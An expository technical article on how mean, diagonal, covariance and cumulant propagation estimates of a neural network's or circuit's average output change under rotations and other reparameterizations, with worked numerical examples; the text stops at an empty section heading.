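# Basis dependence of independence-based estimates of neural network behavior

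## What these estimates are and what it means to change the basis

Researchers usually estimate a neural network's average output by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Other methods don't run the network on any inputs. They start with a simple description of the input distribution and use the weights to calculate how it changes, layer by layer, up to the output. Exact descriptions soon become unmanageable, so these methods simplify at every layer. They may treat the activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) as independent, or keep only their means and covariances.

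The activations of a layer form a vector, and the numbers used to write that vector depend on the basis, the set of directions that serve as axes. Suppose an engineer rotates the axes in one layer of a network and adjusts the neighbouring weights to compensate. The new weights look very different from the old ones, but the network returns the same output on every input, so its average output is also unchanged. Some sample-free methods give the same estimate of that average for both sets of weights, while others give two different estimates, which are then basis-dependent.

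### Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gave estimates of this sort a general form. The three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has also produced much of the later work on the subject. Their heuristic estimator is a procedure that takes the formal definition of a quantity, and any arguments supplied about it, and returns a best guess. It resembles a proof checker, but it doesn't need a complete proof to give an answer. It returns a number even with no arguments, and may return a different number when given more.

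*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no further information, each of the twenty digits has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. Calculating the digit for √101, which is 5, changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. After all twenty digits have been calculated, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

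Most interesting quantities involve products. By default, we presume independence and estimate the mean of a product as the product of the means, unless we know of a reason for correlation. For example, a random integer up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and nothing obvious links the primality of x to that of x + 2. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance of about 1/ln² N that both are prime, and so an estimate of N/ln² N twin prime pairs below N.

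That estimate can be revised. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, and all the known corrections together raise the count by about 30%. A correction can also overturn an estimate completely. The same reasoning predicts N/ln² N pairs of primes x and x + 1, but one number in every such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3.

The presumption of independence always concerns particular quantities, and choosing a basis means choosing those quantities. Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. Their sum and difference carry the same information, since either pair determines the other. But the covariance of X + Y with X − Y is Var X − Var Y, which is 3. Presuming independence therefore gives the correct covariance, zero, for X and Y, but the wrong one for their sum and difference.

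### Why not simply sample

A sampled average, by contrast, depends only on the outputs, so two networks that compute the same function give the same average on the same inputs, whatever their weights. Christiano, Neyman and Xu observe that sampling would give the same estimate for a circuit after cryptographic obfuscation, which rewrites the circuit to hide how it works. They count this against sampling, because an estimate that can be made without understanding the circuit does not explain the circuit's behaviour.

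A more practical complaint about sampling concerns rare events. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a safety example in which a detector flags a model's output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold together. Suppose an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of holding. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, while measuring the three probabilities separately takes about three million. This saving depends entirely on the independence claim. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

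The wish to know why an average has its value is harder to define. ARC calls a method mechanistic if it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network, but concedes that it has no formal definition. Suppose, for example, that a crude argument puts the average of some function of n bits at 0, and that the function then returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because it has accounted for only those hundred inputs and has no argument connecting them to the rest. Sampling will very likely be closer to the truth here, and ARC's position is that there must then be a short explanation that would bring the mechanistic estimate to 1 as well.

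Until recently, it was unclear whether these estimates could compete with sampling on a real computation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed that they can for wide multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of fully connected layers) with random weights. In some cases their error was more than a hundred times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. They have good guarantees only for random networks, not for trained ones. Their procedure takes the weights of a particular network as input, as any mechanistic method must, and a change of basis alters those weights.

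### One layer, and what each method keeps

Let h be the vector of activations that enters a layer. The layer first multiplies h by a weight matrix W, which gives each neuron a weighted sum of the incoming activations. It then applies an elementwise nonlinearity, a function φ that acts on each coordinate of Wh separately. The usual choice is ReLU, max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output, φ(Wh), is the h of the next layer.

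Mean propagation passes forward only the estimated mean of each activation and treats every correlation as zero. Diagonal propagation adds each activation's variance but still treats the covariance between any two different activations as zero. Its name refers to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which holds the variances. Covariance propagation passes forward the mean vector and the whole covariance matrix, and treats the activations as jointly Gaussian. For a layer of 256 neurons, the three methods pass forward 256, 512 and 33,152 numbers, counting each covariance once.

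In a Harvard thesis, Gabriel Wu (2025) introduced the name deduction-projection estimators for methods of this general kind. These methods deduce what the current description becomes after the next operation, then project the result back onto a family of simple distributions, since the exact result seldom belongs to that family. The projection can introduce a dependence on the basis. For example, defining the family of all distributions with independent coordinates requires choosing axes first, while defining the family of all Gaussian distributions does not.

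### Changing the coordinates

A rotation is the mildest change of coordinates. It preserves all lengths and angles, and the inverse of its matrix R is its transpose. An invertible linear map A can also stretch and shear the space. A nonlinear map, such as replacing every positive activation with its logarithm, bends the space. If the activations are isotropic (uncorrelated, with the same variance in every direction), a rotation keeps them isotropic, but stretching one axis does not. Every invertible linear map keeps a Gaussian distribution Gaussian, while a nonlinear map generally does not.

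To count as a reparameterization, a change of coordinates needs compensation elsewhere in the network, so that the function stays the same. For a linear map the next weight matrix can supply all of it. Replace h by Ah and W by WA⁻¹, and

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh.

Suppose h = (3, 1) and a single neuron has weights W = (2, 1), so the weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If A adds the second coordinate to the first, then Ah = (4, 1). The compensated weights WA⁻¹ are (2, −1), and the weighted sum is still 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7. No weight matrix can undo a nonlinear change, so the next layer has to apply the inverse map as an extra step before it multiplies by W.

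The network must also produce Ah in place of h. If h is itself the output of a linear map, h = Vx, then AV replaces V, and the change of basis alters only two weight matrices. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists such a network, two linear layers with nothing between them, as its first example. If h is the output of a nonlinearity, A usually has to remain in the network as a separate linear step, because rotating and then applying ReLU differs from applying ReLU and then rotating. For example, a quarter turn takes (1, −1) to (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the quarter turn takes to (0, 1). This is one reason to regard the neuron basis, in which each coordinate is the activation of one neuron, as special.

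A few linear changes of basis commute with the activation function φ. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes one, a permutation P, which only relabels the neurons. Multiplying the first weight matrix by P and the second by the transpose of P leaves the output unchanged because φ(Pz) = Pφ(z). A layer of n neurons has n! such relabellings, and none of them affects the estimates, since relabelling only reorders the means, variances and covariances. ReLU also commutes with positive rescalings, as max(cz, 0) = c·max(z, 0) for any c > 0. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives a small worked example that combines an invertible change of the inputs, a swap of two hidden coordinates and a positive rescaling of both. Once these changes are compensated for, the new model agrees with the old one on all inputs.

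*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) defines invariance and equivariance for quantities computed from a network's weights w. Let T be a change of the weights that preserves the network's function. A number s(w) is invariant if s(T(w)) = s(w). A matrix M(w) is equivariant if it changes by a known rule, so that M(T(w)) can be computed from M(w) and T alone. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction for the function that the weights represent, which either stays the same or changes predictably.

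We might want the final estimate of an average output to be invariant under a change of basis. The intermediate summaries cannot be invariant, because they describe activations whose coordinates have changed, but it is enough for them to be equivariant. The mean vector is equivariant. If μ is the mean of h, then Aμ is the mean of Ah, and the compensated weights take it to (WA⁻¹)(Aμ) = Wμ, so the mean of the next layer's weighted sums is unchanged. A list of variances is not equivariant in general, because it doesn't determine the variances in the new basis. For example, when two activations each have variance 1, their sum has variance 2 plus twice their covariance. This total can be anything from 0 to 4, and a method that has discarded the covariance cannot determine it.

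### Should the two estimates agree?

One argument that the estimates should agree across bases is that they estimate the average output, which is a property of the function. If a number changes when the function does not, it is a property of the particular set of weights chosen from among equivalent ones, as the *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation* paper puts it in a different setting.

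A more formal argument comes from the six conditions that Christiano, Neyman and Xu place on a reasonable heuristic estimator. One is the presumption of independence. Three others are that the estimate of a constant should be that constant, that irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate, and that repeating or reordering the arguments should not change it either. The remaining two, linearity and respect for proofs, matter most here. Linearity requires the estimate of aX + bY to be a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. Respect for proofs requires that any proof of X ≥ 0 can serve as an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above zero, whatever other arguments accompany it.

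Suppose X and Y are provably equal. Then there are proofs that X − Y ≥ 0 and that Y − X ≥ 0. Once the estimator has both, respect for proofs makes its estimates of X − Y and Y − X non-negative. By linearity, these estimates are negatives of each other, so both are zero and the estimates of X and Y are equal. In a change of basis, X is the average output under the old weights and Y is the average output under the new ones. If the change is linear, X = Y follows almost immediately from the fact that A⁻¹A is the identity.

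The conclusion holds only once the estimator has the proof. One can fairly reply that without the proof the two estimates may reasonably differ, because a heuristic estimator receives an expression, and different expressions can represent the same number. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues even say that an estimator that handles constants correctly must return 2 for "2" but need not return 4 for "2 · 2". On this view, a disagreement between two sets of weights shows that the estimator lacks an argument, which is normal.

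It seems right not to demand that estimates agree across every possible rewriting. An efficient estimator that met this demand would have to give an obfuscated circuit the same estimate as the original, and obfuscation is designed to prevent the analysis such an estimate would need. This defence of disagreement is much weaker for a rotation, where the proof of equivalence takes one line. But the propagation methods have no way to use that proof. In the version of covariance propagation that accepts arguments, an argument is a list of pairs of quantities whose covariance the method should track. Christiano, Neyman and Xu report that cumulant propagation, which extends the approach to higher-order statistics, meets all their conditions except respect for proofs. In one of their examples, X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z. The method is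 not tracking the covariance of X and Z, so it treats it as zero and estimates the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although a square is never negative. For methods like these, agreement between bases has to be built in through equivariant summaries, because it can't be added afterwards by supplying an argument.

Plausible estimates of the same quantity have disagreed before. Christiano, Neyman and Xu discuss the total weight of all round trips that visit each point exactly once in a network of weighted one-way links. One can estimate this total from the average weight of the links leaving each point, or from the average weight of those arriving. The two estimates may differ greatly and can even have opposite signs. For positive weights, Christiano, Neyman and Xu combine them using one further presumption of independence. After a correction for picking the same link twice, the combined estimate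 is typically significantly better than either original. A disagreement may therefore be worth keeping for a while, as a sign that each estimate captures something the other misses.

Disagreement between bases also gives a minimum for the error. The true average is a single number, so if estimates in two bases differ by d, at least one of them is wrong by d/2 or more. Agreement gives no similar limit on the error, since a procedure that always returns zero gives the same estimate in every basis, whatever the true average is. It therefore makes sense to ask of each estimator, whether it is applied to a three-input circuit or a language model, which changes of coordinates alter its estimate, by how much, and what removes the effect.

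## The same function written as two circuits

A Boolean circuit computes an output bit from a few input bits through a fixed sequence of gates. An AND gate returns 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. Christiano and colleagues proposed such circuits as a simple setting for heuristic estimators, which estimate how often a circuit returns 1 when its input bits are independent fair coin flips. Many circuits can compute the same function through different intermediate values. Because an estimator treats these values as independent, rewriting the circuit can change the estimate, much as a change of basis can.

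### A circuit with three input bits

The crudest estimator that Christiano and colleagues describe goes through the gates in order and treats the two inputs of each gate as independent. Each of the circuit's input bits is 1 with probability 1/2. If a gate's inputs are 1 with probabilities p and q, the estimated probability that its output is 1 is pq for AND, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) for OR, and p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) for XOR.

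Their example returns 1 on two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true probability is 2/8. This six-gate circuit fits their description:

[(z₁ OR z₂) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)] XOR [(z₂ OR z₃) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)]

The estimate is 3/4 for each OR gate and 1/2 for z₁ XOR z₃, so it is 3/8 for each AND gate. The estimate for the final XOR gate is then (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, nearly twice the true value.

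Every estimate before the final gate is correct. Although z₁ OR z₂ and z₁ XOR z₃ both depend on z₁, they are independent, because the coin flip z₃ makes z₁ XOR z₃ equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever z₁ and z₂ are. The two AND gates, however, are correlated because they both use z₁ XOR z₃. They are both 1 on two of the eight inputs, a probability of 16/64, while assuming independence gives 9/64. The final gate should exclude those cases, so the estimate excludes too few of them.

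The output is 1 exactly when z₁ and z₃ differ and z₂ is 0, so the same function is

(z₁ XOR z₃) AND NOT z₂.

The same rule now gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is exact. Each input bit appears only once in this circuit, so no gate receives two values that depend on the same bit, and the presumption of independence holds at every gate.

Rewriting a circuit can also push the estimate arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, even when the true probability is 1/2. The circuit z₁ AND z₁ computes z₁, but the rule gives it probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. Joining ten copies of z₁ with AND gates lowers the estimate to 1/1024, and joining them with OR gates raises it to 1023/1024. Christiano and colleagues suggest keeping more information, such as the joint distribution of every pair of gates. In the six-gate circuit, knowing how often both AND gates are 1 would be enough to correct the estimate.

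### Sums and products of real numbers

An arithmetic circuit works with real numbers. Its gates add or multiply, and it may contain constants, so its output is a polynomial in the inputs. Christiano and colleagues assume the inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and estimate the mean of the output.

In mean propagation, an input has mean 0 and a constant has itself as its mean. A sum gate adds the means of its two inputs, and a product gate multiplies them. The sum rule is exact if the incoming means are, while the product rule presumes independence. (Wu and colleagues use the name for a method that also carries one number for the total variance.)

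Mean propagation runs the circuit with each input replaced by its mean, so it returns the polynomial's value at the input means, which here is its constant term. Two circuits for the same polynomial therefore always get the same estimate. But the estimate is 0 for z², whose true mean is 1, and also 0 for the sum of the squares of a hundred inputs, whose true mean is 100.

The Boolean rule also evaluates a polynomial at the input means, but it lacks this protection because two circuits that agree on bits can give different polynomials. On bits, a AND b is the product ab, and a XOR b is a + b − 2ab. The circuit z AND z becomes z², which equals z when z is 0 or 1 but not when z is 1/2. Likewise, the six-gate and three-gate circuits agree on all eight bit inputs, but at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) their polynomials equal 30/64 and 16/64 respectively. Mean propagation therefore gives the same estimate after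 a rewrite that uses only identities true for all real numbers, but may not if an identity holds only for bits.

### Where the brackets go

Covariance propagation computes the mean of z² correctly. Let a and b be two values in the circuit with means α and β, and let c be any earlier value. Covariance propagation combines a and b using the following rules.

| | Sum, a + b | Product, ab |
|---|---|---|
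| Mean | α + β | αβ + Cov(a, b) |
| Covariance with c | Cov(a, c) + Cov(b, c) | β Cov(a, c) + α Cov(b, c) |
| Variance | Var(a) + 2 Cov(a, b) + Var(b) | Var(a) Var(b) + Cov(a, b)² + 2αβ Cov(a, b) + β² Var(a) + α² Var(b) |

The sum rules and the rule for the mean of a product introduce no error of their own. The other two product rules assume that a, b and c are jointly Gaussian. Christiano and colleagues justify this by noting that the Gaussian has the greatest entropy of any distribution with given covariances, so using it assumes as little as possible beyond those covariances. They add that if the true distribution isn't Gaussian, it is unclear in which direction to adjust the guess.

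The assumption makes the estimate depend on the order of multiplication. The true mean of z⁴ is 3. In the form (zz)(zz), the circuit squares z and then squares the result:

- zz has mean 0 × 0 + 1 = 1 and variance 1 × 1 + 1² = 2.
- (zz)(zz) has mean 1 × 1 + 2 = 3.

In the form ((zz)z)z, the circuit multiplies by one factor at a time:

- zz has mean 1, as before, and covariance 0 with z.
- (zz)z has mean 1 × 0 + 0 = 0, and covariance 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 with z.
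- ((zz)z)z has mean 0 × 0 + 1 = 1.

The error comes from the covariance between z³ and z, which is 3 but is estimated as 1. The variables z² and z are uncorrelated, since a large z² is as likely to come from a negative z as from a positive one. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are also independent, so the Gaussian assumption treats z² as independent of z, even though z determines it completely. The method therefore estimates the mean of z² · z · z as the mean of z² times the mean of z · z, which is 1. This omits the covariance between z² and z · z, which is the variance of z², or 2.

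The circuit for (zz)(zz) gives 3 only if it computes zz once and uses it twice. If two separate gates each compute zz, the product rule gives them covariance 0, and the estimate falls to 1. The circuits' estimates differ more at higher powers. For z⁸, squaring three times gives 25 and multiplying by one factor at a time gives 1, while the true mean is 105. For z⁴, also tracking three-way statistics, as cumulant propagation does, is enough to give 3 for all three circuits.

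### Tracking everything up to a degree, or only part of it

Suppose a method keeps the mean of every polynomial of degree at most k in its current variables x. For k = 2, it keeps all the means, variances and covariances. If we switch to new variables y = Ax, where A is invertible, then substituting Ax for y turns any polynomial of degree k in y into one of degree k in x, and the inverse of A turns it back. So the means kept in either set of variables determine those kept in the other.

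The guess about higher-degree terms is also unaffected. Cumulant propagation assumes that the higher cumulants (the statistics that extend means and covariances to higher orders) are zero. A cumulant of sums expands into a sum of cumulants of the same order, just as a covariance does, so if all the cumulants of some order are zero for x, they are also zero for Ax. Multiplication does not guarantee this, because a polynomial of degree 2 in z² has degree 4 in z. The way a product is bracketed therefore matters even for a method that tracks every covariance.

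A linear change can still cause error indirectly if new multiplications follow it. Suppose the uncorrelated X and Y from the previous section, with variances 4 and 1, are Gaussian with mean 0. Computing XY directly gives it variance 4, so the estimate for the mean of (XY)² is 4, which is correct. But XY also equals ((X + Y)² − (X − Y)²)/4. The sum and the difference each have variance 5, and their covariance is 3. Covariance propagation computes these values correctly, so the linear step adds no error. The error comes from the two squaring gates. Covariance propagation correctly gives each square a variance of 50, but it sets the covariance between them to 0 when it is really 18. The estimate for the mean of (XY)² is then 100/16 = 6.25.

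Sparse covariance propagation, which tracks only a supplied list of covariances and treats the rest as zero, is more fragile because the list refers to particular variables. When the variables change, the assumption that a given pair has zero covariance generally becomes a different assumption. The method takes roughly as many operations as there are gates and listed pairs combined, while tracking every covariance in a circuit of n gates takes about n² operations. Its estimate approaches that of the full method as the list grows.

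The negative estimate from the previous section shows how much this can matter. There X, Y and Z had variance 1, Y had covariance 0.9 with each of the others, and taking the covariance of X and Z as zero gave −1.2 for the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)². With U = X − Y and V = Y − Z, the same square is (U − V)². U and V each have variance 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, so setting their covariance to zero gives an estimate of 0.4. Given the known values, the covariance of X and Z must lie between 0.62 and 1, so the true mean lies between 0.04 and 0.8. Both estimates use the same information, but only the one from U and V falls within this range.

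Christiano and colleagues prefer to fill in the missing value with the maximum-entropy guess, which here is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and gives 0.42 for the mean of the square. An invertible linear change of variables shifts the entropy of every distribution by the same amount, so it doesn't change which distribution has the most entropy. The maximum-entropy guess is therefore the same in every basis, given the same known values.

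The same problem arises in a network of two linear layers, y = Az and x = By, when we want the variance of each output. With m variables in each layer, exact calculation requires multiplying whole matrices, which takes about m³ operations by the ordinary method. Tracking only about m of the covariances in y takes about m². Suppose five intermediate values each have variance 1, neighbours have covariance 0.9, and we treat the other covariances as zero. The estimated variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ is then 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2, while filling in the missing covariances by maximum entropy gives about 1. If we instead rotated y to make its coordinates uncorrelated and adjusted B to compensate, the m variances alone would give exact answers. But finding that rotation generally requires the kind of dense matrix calculation that the sparse method is meant to avoid.

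### Negative squares without missing pairs

Christiano and colleagues' main evidence that cumulant propagation fails to respect proofs is that it can give a negative estimate for the expected value of a square. For variances, tracking every covariance prevents this. At higher orders, it can happen even with a single variable and every cumulant tracked up to the chosen order.

In one of their examples, X has mean 0, variance 1 and fourth cumulant 100, and its third and fifth cumulants are 0. The method doesn't track the sixth cumulant, so it takes it to be 0. The fourth moment, which is the mean of X⁴, is 100 + 3 = 103. The sixth moment comes out as 15 + 15 × 100 = 1515. The estimated mean of (100X − X³)² is therefore

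10,000 × 1 − 200 × 103 + 1515 = −9085.

Christiano and colleagues use 100 for the fourth moment and so get −8485, but the sign is the same. The guess for the sixth moment is far too low, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sixth moment times the variance must be at least the square of the fourth moment, which is 10,609. Tracking every cumulant up to order five is unaffected by linear changes of variables, so agreement across bases evidently doesn't guarantee that an estimate is a possible value, let alone an accurate one.

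Maximum entropy does not help either, because no distribution with these properties has the greatest entropy. Adding a very rare, very large value of X can bring the entropy as close as we like to that of a Gaussian, and the sixth moment then grows without limit. We could instead replace any negative estimate for a square with zero, but Christiano and colleagues reject this because it discards the information behind the estimate and, at least in its simple form, violates linearity. They believe the same defect explains why cumulant propagation can assign a Boolean circuit a probability below 0 or above 1.

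### Attempts at a repair

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems drawn from the two-layer example. Both concern positive semidefinite matrices, the symmetric matrices that give every linear combination of the variables a non-negative variance. The first problem is to decide quickly whether a partly filled matrix has any positive semidefinite completion. The second is to quickly construct a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with some known entries of AAᵀ, the covariance matrix of y, given those entries and A. Using such a matrix would rule out negative variances, but it wouldn't by itself make the estimate independent of the basis, since many completions may fit the same entries and any of them would count as a solution.

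Nobody solved either problem completely. The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* reported three partial prizes of $500 and a change of aim. The researchers had hoped for an estimator whose variances would be non-negative in every direction at once, but now expected this to be too hard to compute. Eric Neyman had also proved a related limit. Suppose an argument proves that f(x) ≥ 0 for all x. Unless P = PP, no fast estimator can meet the other conditions and also guarantee a non-negative estimate of f(x) for every x when given only that argument. Few complexity theorists believe that P = PP, which would mean that a fast algorithm could always tell whether a circuit returns 1 on more than half of its inputs.

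Their weaker requirement is that the estimate for a particular x should be non-negative once the estimator has a proof for that x. For variances, this means correcting the covariance matrix each time someone asks about a new direction. This change seems reasonable, but it gives up some basis independence. Being non-negative in every direction doesn't depend on the choice of axes, whereas the new guarantee covers only the directions someone has examined.

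Angell (2024), in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, recast both problems as semidefinite programs, which are optimization problems over positive semidefinite matrices. The solutions depend polynomially on the precision, whereas the prize required a much milder, polylogarithmic dependence. Neyman (2024), in a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studied how to estimate circuits, with linearity and respect for proofs as the central conditions. Some estimators that satisfy both conditions behave unreasonably in other ways, so the conditions are not enough to identify a good estimator.

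In their 2026 version of cumulant propagation, Wu and colleagues changed the method to calculate the statistics of powers of a single variable separately. In wide networks, these statistics are much larger than those of distinct variables, and cutting off the series for them causes a much larger error. The change makes the method more accurate for wide random networks, but the guarantee concerns the squared error averaged over random weights, so it doesn't rule out a negative estimate for a square in a particular circuit. Wu and colleagues list the average outputs of Boolean circuits among the problems that could still be used to test whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling.

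## Treating each neuron as independent

Diagonal propagation is sparse covariance propagation that tracks no covariances, which makes it efficient enough for large networks. But rotating the axes can change its estimate, even when the activations are exactly Gaussian.

### Means and variances through a layer

Suppose the activations h₁, …, hₙ have means μ₁, …, μₙ and variances v₁, …, vₙ. A neuron in the next layer forms the weighted sum z = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b, where b is a constant called the bias. Diagonal propagation gives z the mean m and the variance s²:

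m = w₁μ₁ + … + wₙμₙ + b

s² = w₁²v₁ + … + wₙ²vₙ

The mean is exact if the incoming means are. Diagonal propagation omits the term 2wⱼwₖ Cov(hⱼ, hₖ) that each pair of neurons adds to the true variance.

The method then treats z as Gaussian, because the mean and variance of ReLU(z) have closed forms in that case. Write p for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative distribution function. Then

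mean of ReLU(z) = mΦ(m/s) + s p(m/s)

variance of ReLU(z) = (m² + s²)Φ(m/s) + ms p(m/s) − (mean of ReLU(z))²

When m = 0, the mean is s/√(2π), or about 0.399s, and the variance is about 0.341s². For two layers of n neurons each, the variance rule takes about n² multiplications, as many as running the layer on a single input. Updating a full covariance matrix takes on the order of n³.

These formulas are older than the problem of estimating a network's average output. Frey and Hinton (1998), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, gave them for networks that generate images from hidden causes. To infer an image's hidden causes, they approximated the causes' joint distribution by a product of separate Gaussians, one for each unit, and called this approximation axis-aligned. As a compromise, they suggested grouping a few hidden variables and fitting a full covariance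 matrix within each group.

Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, carried means and variances through whole image-processing networks to estimate each prediction's uncertainty. After every layer, they replaced the distribution of the activations with the product of independent Gaussians closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost when one distribution stands in for another. The closest product matches each neuron's mean and variance. It is the best choice only among distributions that are independent along the neuron axes, and Gast and Roth acknowledge that a layer's outputs need not be independent.

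They tested the method on a network that estimates motion between video frames. Their version processed 38 frames per second, compared with 106 for the ordinary network and 3 for an alternative that averaged 30 random runs. On one benchmark its error was also about 4% lower than the ordinary network's. However, they trained the network with the propagation rules already in place, so its weights could adapt to whatever errors the rules made. The result therefore says little about how well diagonal propagation estimates the average output of a network that someone else has trained in the usual way. (Their printed variance formula also has m where m² should be. For m = 2 and s = 1 it gives a variance of −0.99, while Frey and Hinton's formula gives 0.96.)

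### Two correlated neurons

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear layer computes h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, so h₁ and h₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The next neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂).

The true variance of h₁ + h₂ is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, so the true mean of the neuron's output is √3.6/√(2π) = 0.757. Diagonal propagation omits the covariance, which gives a variance of 2 and an estimated mean of √2/√(2π) = 0.564, about a quarter too low.

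Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are g₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and g₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. Since h₁ + h₂ = √2 g₁, the compensated weights of the next neuron are √2 and 0. The linear layer absorbs the rest of the change and now computes

g₁ = (1.8x₁ + 0.6x₂)/√2

g₂ = (−0.2x₁ + 0.6x₂)/√2

Applying the squared-weight rule to these new weights gives g₁ a variance of (3.24 + 0.36)/2 = 1.8 and g₂ a variance of (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.2. The variance of the weighted sum is then 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, and the estimate is 0.757, which is exact. The method still uses no information about correlations. The network is also the same, but it is written in different coordinates, in which the correlation happens to be zero.

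For a rotation by any angle t, the new coordinates are g₁ = h₁ cos t + h₂ sin t and g₂ = −h₁ sin t + h₂ cos t. Their variances are 1 + 0.8 sin 2t and 1 − 0.8 sin 2t. The compensated weights are cos t + sin t and cos t − sin t, and their squares are 1 + sin 2t and 1 − sin 2t. The squared-weight rule therefore gives the sum a variance of

(1 + sin 2t)(1 + 0.8 sin 2t) + (1 − sin 2t)(1 − 0.8 sin 2t) = 2 + 1.6 sin² 2t.

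Dividing by 2π and taking the square root gives the estimate:

√((1 + 0.8 sin² 2t)/π)

The estimate rises from 0.564 at t = 0 to 0.757 at 45 degrees and falls back to 0.564 at 90 degrees, where the rotation only swaps the two neurons and reverses a sign.

Diagonal propagation instead overestimates the mean output of a neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The true variance of h₁ − h₂ is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the true mean output is 0.252. Diagonal propagation again gives a variance of 2 and an estimate of 0.564, more than twice the true value. With the compensated weights for h₁ − h₂, the same calculation gives √((1 − 0.8 sin² 2t)/π), so this estimate falls as the other neuron's estimate rises.

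| Rotation | Estimate for ReLU(h₁ + h₂) | Estimate for ReLU(h₁ − h₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 15° | 0.618 | 0.505 |
| 30° | 0.714 | 0.357 |
| 45° | 0.757 | 0.252 |
| True mean | 0.757 | 0.252 |

The sign of the error depends on the sign of the omitted term 2w₁w₂ Cov(h₁, h₂). If the covariance is positive, the method underestimates the variance when the two weights have the same sign and overestimates it when they have opposite signs. No fixed correction, such as increasing every variance by some percentage, could therefore correct the estimates for both neurons.

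Errors of opposite sign can also add up when the network's output subtracts one term from another, as in ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The true mean of this output is 0.757 − 0.252 = 0.505. In the neuron basis, diagonal propagation gives both ReLU terms the same mean, so it estimates the output's mean as 0. After the 45-degree rotation, it gives 0.505.

The effect of the variance error also depends on the bias. With a bias of 5, the input to the neuron that adds h₁ and h₂ is almost always positive, so ReLU hardly changes it. The true mean is 5.002 and the estimate in the neuron basis is 5.000. With a bias of −5, the neuron is almost always off. The true mean is about 0.0025 and the estimate is about 0.00007, roughly 35 times too small. The absolute error is about 0.0024 in both cases, but with a bias of −5 it is nearly as large as the true mean.

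### Dropping entries and rotating

Suppose Σ is the covariance matrix of h, and D(Σ) is Σ with every off-diagonal entry set to zero. In the example, Σ has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), so D(Σ) is the identity matrix, which rotation leaves unchanged. If we first apply the 45-degree rotation R, we get RΣRᵀ, which is already diagonal with diagonal entries 1.8 and 0.2, so D leaves it unchanged. Rotating and dropping off-diagonal entries therefore do not commute, and D(RΣRᵀ) generally differs from R D(Σ)Rᵀ.

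Rotating the result back to the original axes shows what the method has retained. After dropping the off-diagonal entries at angle t, the matrix Rᵀ D(RΣRᵀ)R gives h₁ and h₂ a covariance of 0.8 sin² 2t. This is zero in the neuron basis and the full 0.8 at 45 degrees. Diagonal propagation therefore does keep some covariance between the original neurons, and the basis determines how much. By Gast and Roth's measure, the closest product of independent Gaussians loses 0.51 nats of information in the neuron basis and none at 45 degrees. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

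The estimated variances therefore agree in every basis, for every possible next neuron, only if Σ is a multiple of the identity. Some rotation always makes Σ diagonal, and in that basis every estimate is correct. For the estimates to agree, they must also be correct in every other basis, so Σ must be diagonal in all of them. But if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances v₁ and v₂, rotating them by 45 degrees gives a pair with covariance (v₂ − v₁)/2, which is zero only when the variances are equal.

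### Which distributions are independent in every basis?

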